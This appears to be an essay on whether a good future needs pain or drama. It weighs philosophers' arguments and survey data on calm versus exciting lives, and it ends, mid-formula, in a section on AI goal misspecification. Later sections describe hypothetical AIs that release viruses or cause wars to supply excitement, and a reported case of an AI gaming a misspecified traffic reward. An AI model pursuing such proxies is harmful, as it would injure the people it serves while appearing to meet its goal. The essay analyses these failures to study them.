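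1. A world where nothing goes wrong and nobody feels pain or sorrow contains no stories worth reading.
2. If people wouldn't want to read about a world, they wouldn't want to live in it.
3. A good life must therefore contain a little pain.

Yudkowsky doubts both premises. Against the first, he suggests that readers may only need characters to strive for something, and says this might be testable. An experimenter could write two versions of a story about a woman who spends years building a boat, including one in which her brother drowns. If readers found both equally absorbing, a good story would not need that kind of pain.

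He answers the second argument by distinguishing a good story from a good life. As a child he couldn't write fiction, because he made things go well for his characters, as he would have wanted for himself. Most people have never had to escape from assassins, and their lives don't seem emptier for it. A novel about ten happy years of marriage could be tedious even if those were the best years of a person's life.

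Stories also have to exaggerate. Readers are removed from the events, so writers learn to make everything about ten times as intense as it would really be. This is easier with pain, because anyone can cause agony in a few seconds, while producing equally intense pleasure takes great skill, if that is possible at all. Yudkowsky suggests that the greatest stories may be tragedies because "happiness can't shout loud enough" for human readers. If so, suffering is prominent in literature partly because of how human nerves work.

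The same imbalance counts against eventful lives. Yudkowsky cites the experimental rule that a loss hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. By that rule, a family that loses its fortune and later wins it back ends up with the same money but has felt more pain than pleasure.

Yudkowsky doesn't dismiss the argument, because he finds it unpleasant to read stories in which everything goes right. In such stories, the hero defeats the villain with a snap of the fingers, or the villain apologises and they become friends. He compares reading them to hearing a fingernail on a blackboard, and wonders whether living in such a world would feel the same. If so, a reader's irritation would be an early sign of a real problem. But the lack of achievement may irritate readers more than the lack of pain. A hero who wins without effort is much like a chess player whose opponent lets her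 win. Yudkowsky also considers changing people's brains to remove the feeling, if nothing justifies keeping it.

Even if both premises were true, the argument would require very little hardship. One serious disappointment would be enough, and nothing in the argument implies that more pain makes a life better. People in a gentler world could still enjoy the old stories, just as readers now enjoy the *Iliad* without having lived through a siege. An AI that reversed the second premise, and put people through a war like the one in the *Iliad* because they like reading about it, would confuse enjoying a story with wanting to live through its events.

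### Ending all suffering or only the worst of it

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will replace pain with a motivational system based on "heritable gradients of bliss". Even people's worst moments would be pleasant, but they would still feel better at some times than at others, which would give them a reason to avoid injuries such as burns.

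Decision theory suggests how this could work. An agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, makes the same choices if every outcome becomes better by the same amount c, because

E[U + c] = E[U] + c.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of −50 to a burned hand and +10 to a warm one. Adding 100 to each gives 50 and 110, and the agent still prefers the warm hand by 60 points.

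Human brains are more complicated. *Serious Stories* notes that they have separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, and that people get used to what they have. If nobody ever experienced anything worse than a speck of dust in the eye, the speck might come to feel like torture. Yudkowsky guesses that people could prevent this if they understood the brain better. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and he has never heard that mild pleasures become unbearable to them. They have to inspect themselves for cuts and burns, so pain is useful, but something less unpleasant might serve the same purpose.

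Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is probably right about what is feasible, but he is drawn to an alternative he calls the path of courage. It would remove pain that destroys people and make them strong enough to bear the rest.

| Kind of trouble | Path of courage | Pearce's abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Burning a finger | It still hurts | A warning without suffering |
| Guilt at hurting a friend | Remains | A reason to stop, without suffering |
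| The end of a love affair | Still painful | Less joy than before, but no misery |
| Drudgery that makes people suicidal | Gone | Gone |
| Starvation and AIDS | Gone | Gone |

Neither proposal leaves room for the worst troubles of an eventful future, such as wars and epidemics, but the two differ on more ordinary ones. Yudkowsky also rejects leaving things as they are. Nobody designed the world to contain the right amount of pain, so it probably contains too much or too little, and he finds it hard to believe that it contains too little.

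He prefers the path of courage mainly out of caution. He doesn't know how much of human nature engineers could delete before the rest collapsed into something much simpler. But he suspects he may just be afraid of a larger change. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery might not feel that the world had already changed enough, and might see no reason to keep the pain of a broken heart. *Romeo and Juliet* might mean less to each generation. He asks whether there would be any point in delaying the last step, and ends the essay with "I don't know."

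His uncertainty matters for a preserver because abolishing suffering could be hard to reverse. People who no longer suffered might have trouble understanding why anyone had wanted to keep the capacity for it. But if abolition were delayed, people would go on suffering in the meantime. Yudkowsky's argument from caution supports keeping the capacity for some kinds of pain until people understand it better, but it doesn't support causing pain.

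### The shape of a life

J. David Velleman's "Well-Being and Time" (1991) offers a different argument for trouble, based on the order in which good and bad things happen. One person has a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, struggles as a young adult, and then finds success and a peaceful retirement. Another has a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters in middle age and a miserable old age. Suppose both lives contain the same total welfare, added up moment by moment. Velleman expects most people to think the first life is better. If they are right, the value of a life depends on its narrative shape as well as on that total.

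A life that improves must start lower than it ends. This could support an argument for trouble, since a preserver that wanted lives to improve might arrange for them to begin badly. The ratings below, from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent) for each stage of four invented lives, show why it need not.

| Life | Childhood | Early adulthood | Middle age | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep rise | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
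| Steep decline | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Gentle rise | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 20 |
| Rise from a good start | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 31 |

Velleman compares the first two lives. His comparison is no reason to choose the first over the fourth, which also improves throughout, has no bad period and has a much higher sum. A preserver that damaged someone's childhood to make her later years look better would lower the sum of her life to give it a shape it could have had anyway.

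Velleman's own explanation strengthens the argument, and it doesn't depend on well-being rising over time. He thinks later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. For example, one man might divorce after ten unhappy years of marriage and then find happiness with someone else. Another might have ten equally unhappy years, but he and his wife learn from them and become happy together. Velleman holds that the second man's life may go better even if both men enjoy the same amount of happiness, because his bad years contributed to the good ones.

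On this account, something may have to go wrong before a person can redeem it, and some couples say they wouldn't give up their hard years. But those couples' marriages survived. Divorced people might answer differently, and few people in either group would wish ten miserable years on their children. Effort can also give earlier years meaning without misfortune, as when a violinist's first concert makes her years of practice worthwhile.

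In "Against Narrativity" (2004), Galen Strawson argues against the claims that people naturally experience their lives as narratives and that they should. Some people, whom he calls Diachronic, think of the self they are now as something that was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Episodic people have little sense of this, even though they remember their past well. Strawson counts himself among them and thinks they can live just as good a life.

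A follower of Velleman could reply that the shape of a life may matter to people who never think about it, as their health does. But Velleman links the value of a whole life to the ability to care about it. He thinks a cow has better and worse moments but no interest in how they add up to a life, because it can't think of itself as lasting through time. Strawson has that ability but little interest in seeing his life as a story. It isn't obvious why an improving plot would make him better off, and it's even less obvious that anyone should give him a bad year to make one possible.

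### When no practical problems remain

Removing disasters would still leave people with plenty of useful work. Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he supposes that humanity has developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. In this "solved world", machines can do every practical task better than people can. Bostrom points out that people would lose their jobs and also the practical reasons for many leisure activities. Someone who runs to stay fit could take a drug with the same effect, and an AI could choose a better coat for her than she would find by shopping. He calls this deep redundancy.

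Bostrom thinks that people could still have purposes. They could set goals for themselves or one another that only their own efforts can achieve, as players of a game do. Other purposes might remain without anyone inventing them. For example, a woman may want to honour her grandmother by continuing a family tradition herself, which a machine can't do for her. These purposes are less urgent than fighting an epidemic, so a person who wanted her work to save lives would miss something. A preserver could bring back urgency by releasing a virus, but the doctors would only be repairing damage that the preserver had done to give them work.

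Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom from the question of whether a life is objectively interesting. Technology could remove the feeling, as it did for the people reliving their town's happiest day. Life could still become less interesting if interest depends on fundamental discoveries, because a civilisation may eventually make most of them. But this already happens within ordinary lives. A baby learns that the world contains lasting objects and other people, and no adult discovers anything as important for herself. Adults still find plenty of smaller things to interest them, such as a friend's character or a new piece of music. Whether that would be enough for a million years is as uncertain as it was for Makropulos.

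### How much trouble the arguments support

The arguments differ in how much trouble they could justify, even on a generous reading:

| Argument | The most trouble it could support |
|---|---|
| Described utopias repel people | Demanding work, and small wants such as hunger before a meal |
| Endless life is boring | Unfamiliar projects, including some that fail |
| A world without pain has no good stories | Ordinary sorrows, such as a broken heart |
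| A good life has a good shape | Setbacks that a person can learn from and recover from |
| A solved world lacks purpose | Obstacles that people set for themselves or one another |

The case for keeping ordinary sorrow is the most uncertain, and Yudkowsky's hesitation over it seems reasonable. People may lose something important if nobody can grieve, although the claim that stories need pain is a weak reason to think so. The case for novelty is much stronger, but it supports variety, which people can have without suffering.

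None of the arguments applies to the two wars and the epidemic in the eventful future. A man who dies at twenty in one of those wars has no later years in which to redeem what happened to him, and all his projects end with him. By Williams's and Velleman's standards, his death is among the worst things that can happen to a life, however good a story it makes for the survivors.

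## Contentment and how eventful a life people choose

The arguments for keeping some trouble in utopia rest mostly on thought experiments and readers' tastes. We can also judge how eventful a good future should be by asking people what sort of life they want. Psychologists have done this in more than a hundred countries, and most people choose calm or happiness over excitement. But a sizeable minority want something livelier, and the answers vary with the question asked.

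### What contentment is

Contentment means being satisfied with one's life and feeling calm about it. A woman who sits in her garden after a day's work, pleased with how things are going, is content. A heavily sedated patient feels no distress, but he is numb rather than content, because he feels no pleasure and isn't judging his life. A prisoner who has stopped hoping for release may be as quiet as the woman, but he is resigned, and he would leave at once if someone unlocked the door. Contentment doesn't require idleness, since the woman may have spent her day digging or teaching a difficult class.

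Surveys support the idea that contentment is more than the absence of distress. In 2020, the Gallup World Poll asked people whether they felt at peace with their lives, whether the various aspects of their lives were in balance, and whether they had felt calm for much of the previous day. *Mental Balance in 116 Nations* (Joshanloo, 2022) combined the answers into a score for each country. The score correlated at 0.58 with how much people smiled, laughed and enjoyed themselves (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), and less strongly, at 0.46, with low levels of worry, sadness, stress and anger. If high scores had reflected widespread numbness, they would have gone with less enjoyment as well as less distress.

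Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, gave the best-known philosophical defence of contentment. He thought that pleasure was the goal of life, but that the greatest pleasure was to have no pain in the body and no disturbance in the mind. He argued that once a person is no longer hungry, finer food varies her pleasure but doesn't increase it. Some desires, such as the desire for plain food, are natural and easy to satisfy. Others, such as the desire for fame, have no limit, so a person who pursues them will always be anxious. Epicurus lived among friends in a garden and once asked for a small pot of cheese so that he could have a feast when he liked.

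On this view, excitement can add nothing to a life that is already free from disturbance, and an eventful future would bring risks without any gain. That seems too strong, because someone who is comfortable and untroubled can still hear a wonderful concert and feel that it made her evening better. But a preserver can accept that calm is a real pleasure without accepting that it is the highest one.

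A more serious objection is that people can become content by lowering their hopes. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been deprived learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that they are well off. An Epicurean can reply that people should give up only empty desires, such as the desire for fame. But a girl who stops wanting to read because nobody will teach her has given up something worth having. Her contentment would be better evidence that she is well off if she still felt it once she knew what reading offers and had a real chance to learn.

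Lowered hopes probably don't explain most of the contentment that surveys find. If they did, contentment should be about as common in poor countries as in rich ones. According to the World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony*, 90.4% of people in Finland said their lives were in balance, compared with 20.2% in Zimbabwe. Across countries, national income per person correlated with balance at 0.69 and with feeling at peace at 0.48. Individuals may still have lowered their hopes, especially since being "at peace with your life" can mean having accepted a bad situation.

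### Calm lives and exciting lives

The same poll asked people whether they would rather live an exciting life or a calm one. Worldwide, 74.3% chose a calm life, 17.4% chose an exciting one and about 8% said both. Crabtree and Lai's *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life* gives slightly different totals of 72% and 16%, and reports that calm led by at least 15 percentage points in 114 of the 116 countries and territories. The exceptions were Georgia, where more people chose excitement, and Vietnam, which had no clear preference.

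| Region | Chose exciting | Said both | Chose calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 24% | 7% | 68% |
| United States and Canada | 22% | 3% | 75% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18% | 12% | 70% |
| South Asia | 16% | 24% | 56% |
| Latin America | 15% | 3% | 82% |
| East Asia | 10% | 3% | 85% |

Joshanloo found that 75.0% of women and 69.6% of men chose a calm life. The average age was 41 among people who chose it and 36 among everyone else.

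This is strong evidence against the idea that people generally want eventful lives, but the timing may have exaggerated the preference. Gallup asked the question during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people had reason to want calm, and nobody had asked it on this scale before. People could also interpret the question differently. A mountaineer might choose a calm life because she wants a secure home between climbs. The large share of South Asians who answered "both" suggests that many people don't see calm and excitement as opposites.

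### Happy, meaningful and psychologically rich lives

In another group of surveys, people choose among three kinds of life. The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and his colleagues argue that some people want a psychologically rich life, one full of varied, interesting and perspective-changing experiences that need not be pleasant. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* contrasts this with a happy life, which has comfort, joy and security, and a meaningful life, which has purpose and significance. A student who spends a year abroad, gets lost, falls ill and comes home with a different view of her own country has had a rich year, though perhaps not a happy one.

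Oishi's team asked people in nine countries whether they would choose a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life if they could have only one. Scientific American reports that 49.7% to 69.9% chose the happy life, depending on the country, and 14.2% to 38.5% chose the meaningful one. About 7% to 17% chose the psychologically rich life. People who could instead pick individual features for their ideal life chose some from all three, according to The Psychologist.

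People chose richness much more often when the question was about regret. The team asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most and how their lives would have differed if they could undo it. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

The results are compatible because someone can prefer a happy life overall and still want more variety than she has. Suppose a woman values a life with h units of happiness and r units of richness at

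V = 2√h + √r.

Suppose a woman values a life with 100 units of happiness and no richness at 20, and a life with 100 units of richness and no happiness at 10. Between the two, she would choose the happy life. But if her actual life has 64 units of happiness and 4 of richness, five more units of happiness would add about 0.6 to its value, while five more of richness would add 1. She may therefore regret a missed adventure more than a missed comfort. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common wherever people get less from each extra unit of something they already have.

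Hindsight probably affects regret too. A man who regrets turning down a job in Argentina knows that his cautious life turned out tolerably well. He can imagine the adventure without the loneliness or illness it might have brought, whereas someone choosing a whole life has to accept its risks. The regret question is therefore better evidence for a desire for somewhat more variety than for a willingness to give up security to get it.

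The psychologist Todd Kashdan, in *Psychological Richness*, doubts that many people want richness unless someone suggests it. When Oishi's team asked people to describe their ideal lives in their own words, they mentioned family, work, money, stability and peace. Richness appeared mostly after researchers put it on a checklist. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but people answering open questions may name whatever they are most afraid of losing.

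Psychologically rich lives can also be painful. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) looked for the emotions that best predicted happy, meaningful and psychologically rich lives in two studies, of 158 and 435 people. Grief was among the best predictors of a rich life in both studies, along with passion and delight in one and thrill and compassion in the other. But the studies don't show that grief makes a life richer. People who travel widely and form many close friendships may have more to lose. In the larger study, people with rich lives also reported relatively little hate, which suggests that their lives weren't full of feuds.

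### Excitement compared with other values

People who enjoy excitement may still think that other things matter more. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used samples from 63 nations to compare the importance of the ten Schwartz values. Respondents rated how important each item was as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (supremely important). The table gives the average ratings for six of the ten values, adjusted for national differences in how people use the scale.

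| Value | Adults in 13 nations | Teachers in 56 nations | Students in 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Stimulation came eighth or ninth out of ten in all three groups. Its average was still well above zero, so people gave it some importance, as they did every other value. AI models don't rank it especially high either when answering questions about values.

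A low score for stimulation doesn't necessarily mean that people place little value on challenge. Schwartz's definition of stimulation includes challenge, but the items that measure stimulation are a daring life, a varied life and an exciting life. Choosing one's own goals, which is essential to challenge, belongs to self-direction, along with curiosity, creativity and freedom. Self-direction ranked second or third everywhere. A violinist who devotes years to a concerto might therefore score high on self-direction and low on stimulation.

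The order may partly reflect what societies teach. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that parents and teachers encourage values that help groups cooperate and get work done. Excitement mainly benefits the person who feels it, so others have little reason to promote it. If they are right, people may want more excitement than their ratings of it as a guiding principle suggest. But they also cite studies in which people's answers predicted behavior such as voting and career choice, so the ratings aren't just what people think they should say.

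The ranking also has exceptions. The average respondent in the black African samples put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively attribute this to growing up in large households, where people have little privacy and depend heavily on one another. They warn that data from several of these samples were unreliable.

### Cultures of calm and cultures of excitement

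Cultures differ in which feelings they value. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes the feelings people have from the feelings they would like to have. *Affective dynamics following immersive art in a Chinese context* summarises her findings that East Asians value calm more, and excitement less, than European Americans do. According to *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, people in Latin America tend to value excitement over calm because lively displays of emotion help them form relationships.

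Yet 82% of Latin Americans in the Gallup poll chose a calm life, almost as many as in East Asia. Both findings can be true, because someone can love loud parties and still want a steady job and a safe street. The difference may also come from who took part. The World Happiness Report notes that most studies comparing East and West in this area have used college students, and in Schwartz and Bardi's data students valued stimulation considerably more than teachers did. For a preserver, the gap is a reason not to infer a people's preferred way of life from its festivals and songs.

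Cultures also differ in how much happiness people want. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, asked people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and other goods, as if they could have as much as they liked. The first study covered 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, including Chile, Japan, Russia and the United States. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ideal for most personal qualities was between 70 and 80, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. People were much more likely to want perfect health than perfect happiness. When they were asked how long they would choose to live if a pill kept them young for ever, the median answer was 120 years.

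Ideals were lower in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan. Hornsey's team thinks that Buddhism, Taoism and similar traditions encourage people there to see good and bad as parts of one whole. A second study, in 27 countries, found a similar pattern. The Philippines and Indonesia, which are collectivist but lack these traditions, resembled the countries with higher ideals, so collectivism alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

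Matthew Hornsey concludes that people want good things but "not to the exclusion of other darker experiences". If so, many people would prefer Yudkowsky's path of courage to the abolition of suffering. But choosing 75 out of 100 as an ideal level of happiness doesn't show that someone also wants sorrow. She might think that 100 means a manic state in which she couldn't concentrate, she might avoid the ends of any scale, or she might rather be calm than elated.

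In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) used data on ideal life satisfaction from 61 countries. They concluded that wanting as much happiness as possible is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. People elsewhere may give more weight to harmony, meaning, spirituality or family. An AI that maximised everyone's happiness could therefore impose one culture's ideal on the rest, much as an AI that maximised excitement would.

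### Electric shocks in an empty room

A well-known experiment seems to show that people will hurt themselves to escape peace and quiet. *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports 11 studies in which people sat alone for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. In one study, 15 people who spent the time thinking rated their enjoyment at 3.2 out of 9 on average. Another 15, who could read, listen to music or use the web, rated theirs at 6.9.

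In a different study, students felt a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and a button that would repeat the shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man did so 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred the pain.

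In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed the data and disagreed. Of the 42 students, 57% never pressed the button. On average, the students described the time alone as "somewhat enjoyable". Those who shocked themselves had enjoyed the time about as much as those who hadn't, and had rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. When the researchers asked the 18 students who had pressed the button why they did it, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom.

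Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and that the results surprised them. Their comparison of thinking with reading and music shows that people usually prefer having something to do, but not that thinking is unpleasant, because people can like one activity less than another and still like it.

Newer experiments support the curiosity explanation. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments with 254 people, in which the researchers adjusted the shock so that each person found it slightly painful. Between 59% and 89% shocked themselves. People who only wanted to be distracted from thinking should have chosen the mildest distraction available, but 88% still shocked themselves in an experiment that also offered a button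 that did nothing. In another experiment, the researchers helped some people to think pleasant thoughts and others to think unpleasant ones, but this made no clear difference to how many shocked themselves.

People also pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes, although boredom should have grown over time. Fewer people shocked themselves when everyone had tried each type of shock beforehand (80%, compared with 89% in the first experiment), as one would expect if curiosity was the motive. Eder and colleagues call this drop significant, but their test treats the 89% as exact. With groups of 59 and 70 people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

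Whatever the motive, the experiments show that many people will accept a little pain for a new experience. Other work confirms that people dislike monotony. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, participants chose repeatedly between an option that always produced the same sound or picture and one that could produce any of hundreds. They soon chose the varied option about 80% of the time.

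A preserver that kept people safe in bare rooms would therefore make most of them miserable rather than content. The woman in the garden has her plants, her work and her neighbours, while the students had to hand over even their phones and pens. The shocks were also brief, and the students could stop at any time, so their choice to press the button is no evidence that they would accept pain they couldn't control.

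### A risky world and an adventurous minority

All of these people live in a world with wars, unemployment and disease. Someone who fears losing her home has good reason to choose a calm life, and might choose differently if she had never known danger. The World Happiness Report found some support for this, since an exciting life was more popular in richer countries (a correlation of 0.37). In Iceland, one of the safest countries in the world, only 53.2% chose a calm life.

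The evidence is mixed on whether contentment leads people to choose more eventful lives. Joshanloo found no significant link between a country's wealth and the share of its people who chose calm. Calm was slightly more popular in countries where people reported more worry, sadness, stress and anger, but he concludes that researchers don't yet know much about what determines the preference. Most people in Western Europe also chose calm, though most of them are fairly safe. A contented future might make people more adventurous, but we can't tell by how much from present-day surveys.

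Averages also don't show that some people want much more adventure than their neighbours. If 16% of the world's adults would rather live an exciting life, that is roughly 900 million people. Suppose 80 people in a village of 100 want an excitement level of 2 out of 10, and the other 20 want a level of 8. The average is 3.2, so a preserver that gave everyone the average life would bore the adventurous villagers and unsettle the rest.

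Even the adventurous minority may not want drama. "An exciting life" probably makes most people think of travel, romance or a risky business rather than a siege. Many of those who want an exciting life might refuse a one-in-twenty chance of dying in a war to get it, but none of these surveys included this question. Researchers could describe two lives in detail, including the chances of bereavement, injury and early death in each, and ask both people who have lived in safety and people who have lived through war which they would choose.

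## When the weight given to drama becomes a distortion

Most people say they would choose a calm life, but many also regret having had too little variety. An AI that valued eventful lives would therefore be partly right about people, but it could still do them great harm. A taste for drama can reflect a real value and also distort it, in either of two ways. The AI could give eventfulness too much weight, like a cook who knows that soup needs salt but adds ten times too much. It could also confuse something people value with something that resembles it, like a cook who mistakes washing soda for salt and ruins the soup however carefully he measures.

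### Giving a real value the wrong weight

An invented model shows how a wrong weight does damage. Let e be how eventful a woman's life is, starting from 0, and let the value of that life to her be

V = we − e²/2.

The term w·e is what she gains from events, such as interest and good memories, and w is how much she values them. The term e²/2 is the worry, exhaustion and loss that events bring her, which grows faster than the gain. V is highest when e equals w, so if w is 2, her best life has an e of 2 and a value of 2.

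Suppose an AI knows all of this except w, which it infers from human writing. It will set e equal to whatever weight it infers.

| Weight the AI infers | Eventfulness it chooses | Value to her | Loss compared with her best life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | −6 | 8 |

Her loss is half the square of the error in the weight w. Doubling the weight causes the same loss as ignoring it, and tripling it causes four times that loss. The AI can't reduce the weight below zero, so the loss from undervaluing events is at most 2, but the loss from overvaluing them has no upper limit.

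The apparent case for erring on the side of calm depends on the formula. With V = 2 ln e − e, the best e is still 2, but the value falls without limit as e approaches zero. An AI that removed all events would then do far more harm than one that tripled the weight. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that repeats one perfect experience for ever. If he is right that its future has lost nearly everything of value, it would be an example of the harm from too little drama.

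Researchers have looked for the best level of eventfulness in real lives, but they have counted only misfortunes. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*, a paper on trauma and memory, cites an earlier study that followed more than 2,000 people. Those who had experienced moderate adversity reported better mental health and higher life satisfaction than those who had experienced a lot or none. But *Introducing two types of psychological resilience* found that life satisfaction fell as the number of stressful events rose (a correlation of −0.31), and a curve fitted the data no better than a straight line. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* also links more adverse events to lower life satisfaction and more depressive symptoms.

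The evidence that some difficulty is better than none is therefore mixed, at least for misfortune. Even if the peak among those 2,000 people is real, hardship may not have caused it, because people who report no adversity may be unusual in other ways.

An inflated weight can also be hard to notice while an AI is weak. Suppose the woman's life has an e of 1, and an AI that wrongly believes w is 6 can raise e only to 2. Her life improves, and its developers conclude that it understands her. If it later becomes able to raise e to 6, it will make her much worse off without having changed its goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, that a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe by pursuing its goal unless that goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. An AI with sufficiently limited capabilities can still use an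 imperfect goal to improve on the present.

### Using one weight for different people

An AI could also infer the average weight correctly and still harm nearly everyone. If one person has a w of 1 and another has a w of 5, the average is 3. The AI then gives both an e of 3, and each loses 2 compared with the life that suits them best. The cautious one ends up with a value of −1.5 and would have been better off with no events at all. Better data about the average wouldn't help, because 3 is already the best single level for both. If each person chose their own e, neither would lose anything.

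Common training methods carry this risk. Developers typically ask many people which of two answers they prefer, then fit a single reward model, a system that predicts which answers people will like. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) says this model represents a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that developers often can't tell who made which comparison, so they can't easily separate the cautious people from the adventurous ones. Comparisons also don't directly show how much each person has at stake. In the example, the adventurous person's best life is worth 12.5 to her and the cautious person's only 0.5, but each would tell the AI only which life they preferred.

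Letting people choose works only when they can live differently without affecting one another. A woman can climb mountains while her neighbour gardens, but if she races cars down their street at night, he loses sleep. A war brings much the same upheaval to everyone in a city, so it is a poor way to provide excitement even for people who want a lot of it.

### Counting the wrong thing

No change of weight will help an AI that has confused two different things. A challenge that a person has accepted can add value to her life, while trouble that others impose on her usually subtracts from it. Let c be the amount of accepted challenge and t the amount of imposed trouble, and suppose that

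V = 2c − c²/2 − t.

An AI that learned about both from stories might count them together as drama, d = c + t.

| Future | Accepted challenge (c) | Imposed trouble (t) | Drama (d) | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A town learns the violin | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half as many lessons, and a mild epidemic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A severe epidemic | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The AI gives all three futures the same score because they contain the same amount of drama. The weight sets how much drama the AI seeks, but no weight would make it prefer the violins to the epidemic. It would probably choose whichever future was easiest to bring about. It could start an epidemic by releasing one virus, whereas teaching a town the violin would take many teachers and several years.

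Courage and disaster appear together so often in stories that it is easy to confuse valuing one with valuing the other. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses measures that stand in for a value only because they correlate with it, and notes that the correlation may disappear once someone starts to maximise the measure. A flood in a novel usually comes with a rescue because the novelist wanted to write about one. If an AI caused real floods, people would drown, and there would be no guarantee that anyone would act heroically.

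Research on work stress gives some evidence that two kinds of difficulty can have different effects. Psychologists separate challenge stressors, such as mentally demanding work, from hindrance stressors, such as job insecurity and conflicts with colleagues. According to earlier findings cited in *Teacher Well-Being in Chinese Universities*, university teachers with more challenge stressors were more engaged in their work, while those with more hindrance stressors were less engaged. Teachers with more of either kind were more exhausted. *Toward a better understanding of the health impairment process* also warns that both kinds may harm well-being. But a heavy workload isn't necessarily a challenge someone has accepted, so the two kinds of stressor only roughly match c and t.

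In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AIs on nine flawed goals in small simulations and measured how well the results served the true goals. One of the four goals with the right aims but the wrong weights caused serious trouble, as did three of the four that used the wrong variables. The ninth goal, which measured the right thing in too small an area, also failed.

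In one of the wrong-variable cases, an AI controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The researchers wanted it to shorten journeys but rewarded it for raising the average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the motorway traffic never had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars were stuck. The more capable system did more harm with the same wrong variable, though nine hand-picked cases can't show how common each error is.

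### Mistaking a means for an end

An AI that learns from people's choices may also treat hardship as something they want for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that can't tell the difference will keep serving her vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

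They then prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can produce the worst possible result. Their example can be retold with a pianist. Her ordinary days are worth 0 to her, a gruelling day of rehearsal is worth −1, and a concert is worth 100. Each concert requires one day of rehearsal, and she then has to wait about 100 ordinary days for the next opportunity. Her life is worth

(100 − 1) / 102 ≈ 0.97

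a day on average. Now suppose an AI has watched her choose to rehearse and concludes that a rehearsal is worth 5. By its reckoning, her present life is worth (100 + 5) / 102, or about 1.03 a day, while a life of nothing but rehearsal is worth 5 a day. It therefore keeps her rehearsing for ever and cancels the concerts, which leaves her with −1 a day.

The proof covers only simple cases in which the reward comes rarely and someone can repeat the hardship at will, but hardship and triumph often fit that description. Real pianists may also value some of the practice for its own sake, so an AI that treated all effort as purely undesirable would be wrong too.

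### Leaving things out of the goal

A goal can do harm through what it omits, even if everything in it is worth wanting. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early mathematical account of this. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI's goal mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI reaches a final state, every attribute its goal omits will be at the lowest possible level.

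Suppose an AI's goal includes excitement but not safety. As long as some safety remains, the AI could raise its score by giving up a little safety and using the freed resources to create more excitement. It therefore hasn't maximized its score until no safety is left to give up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify conditions under which people end up worse off than any level one cares to name, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Neth objects that these conditions rule out any limit to how bad things can get, and that real attributes may not fall so far. He gives an example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where total value is x + y and resources require

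2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

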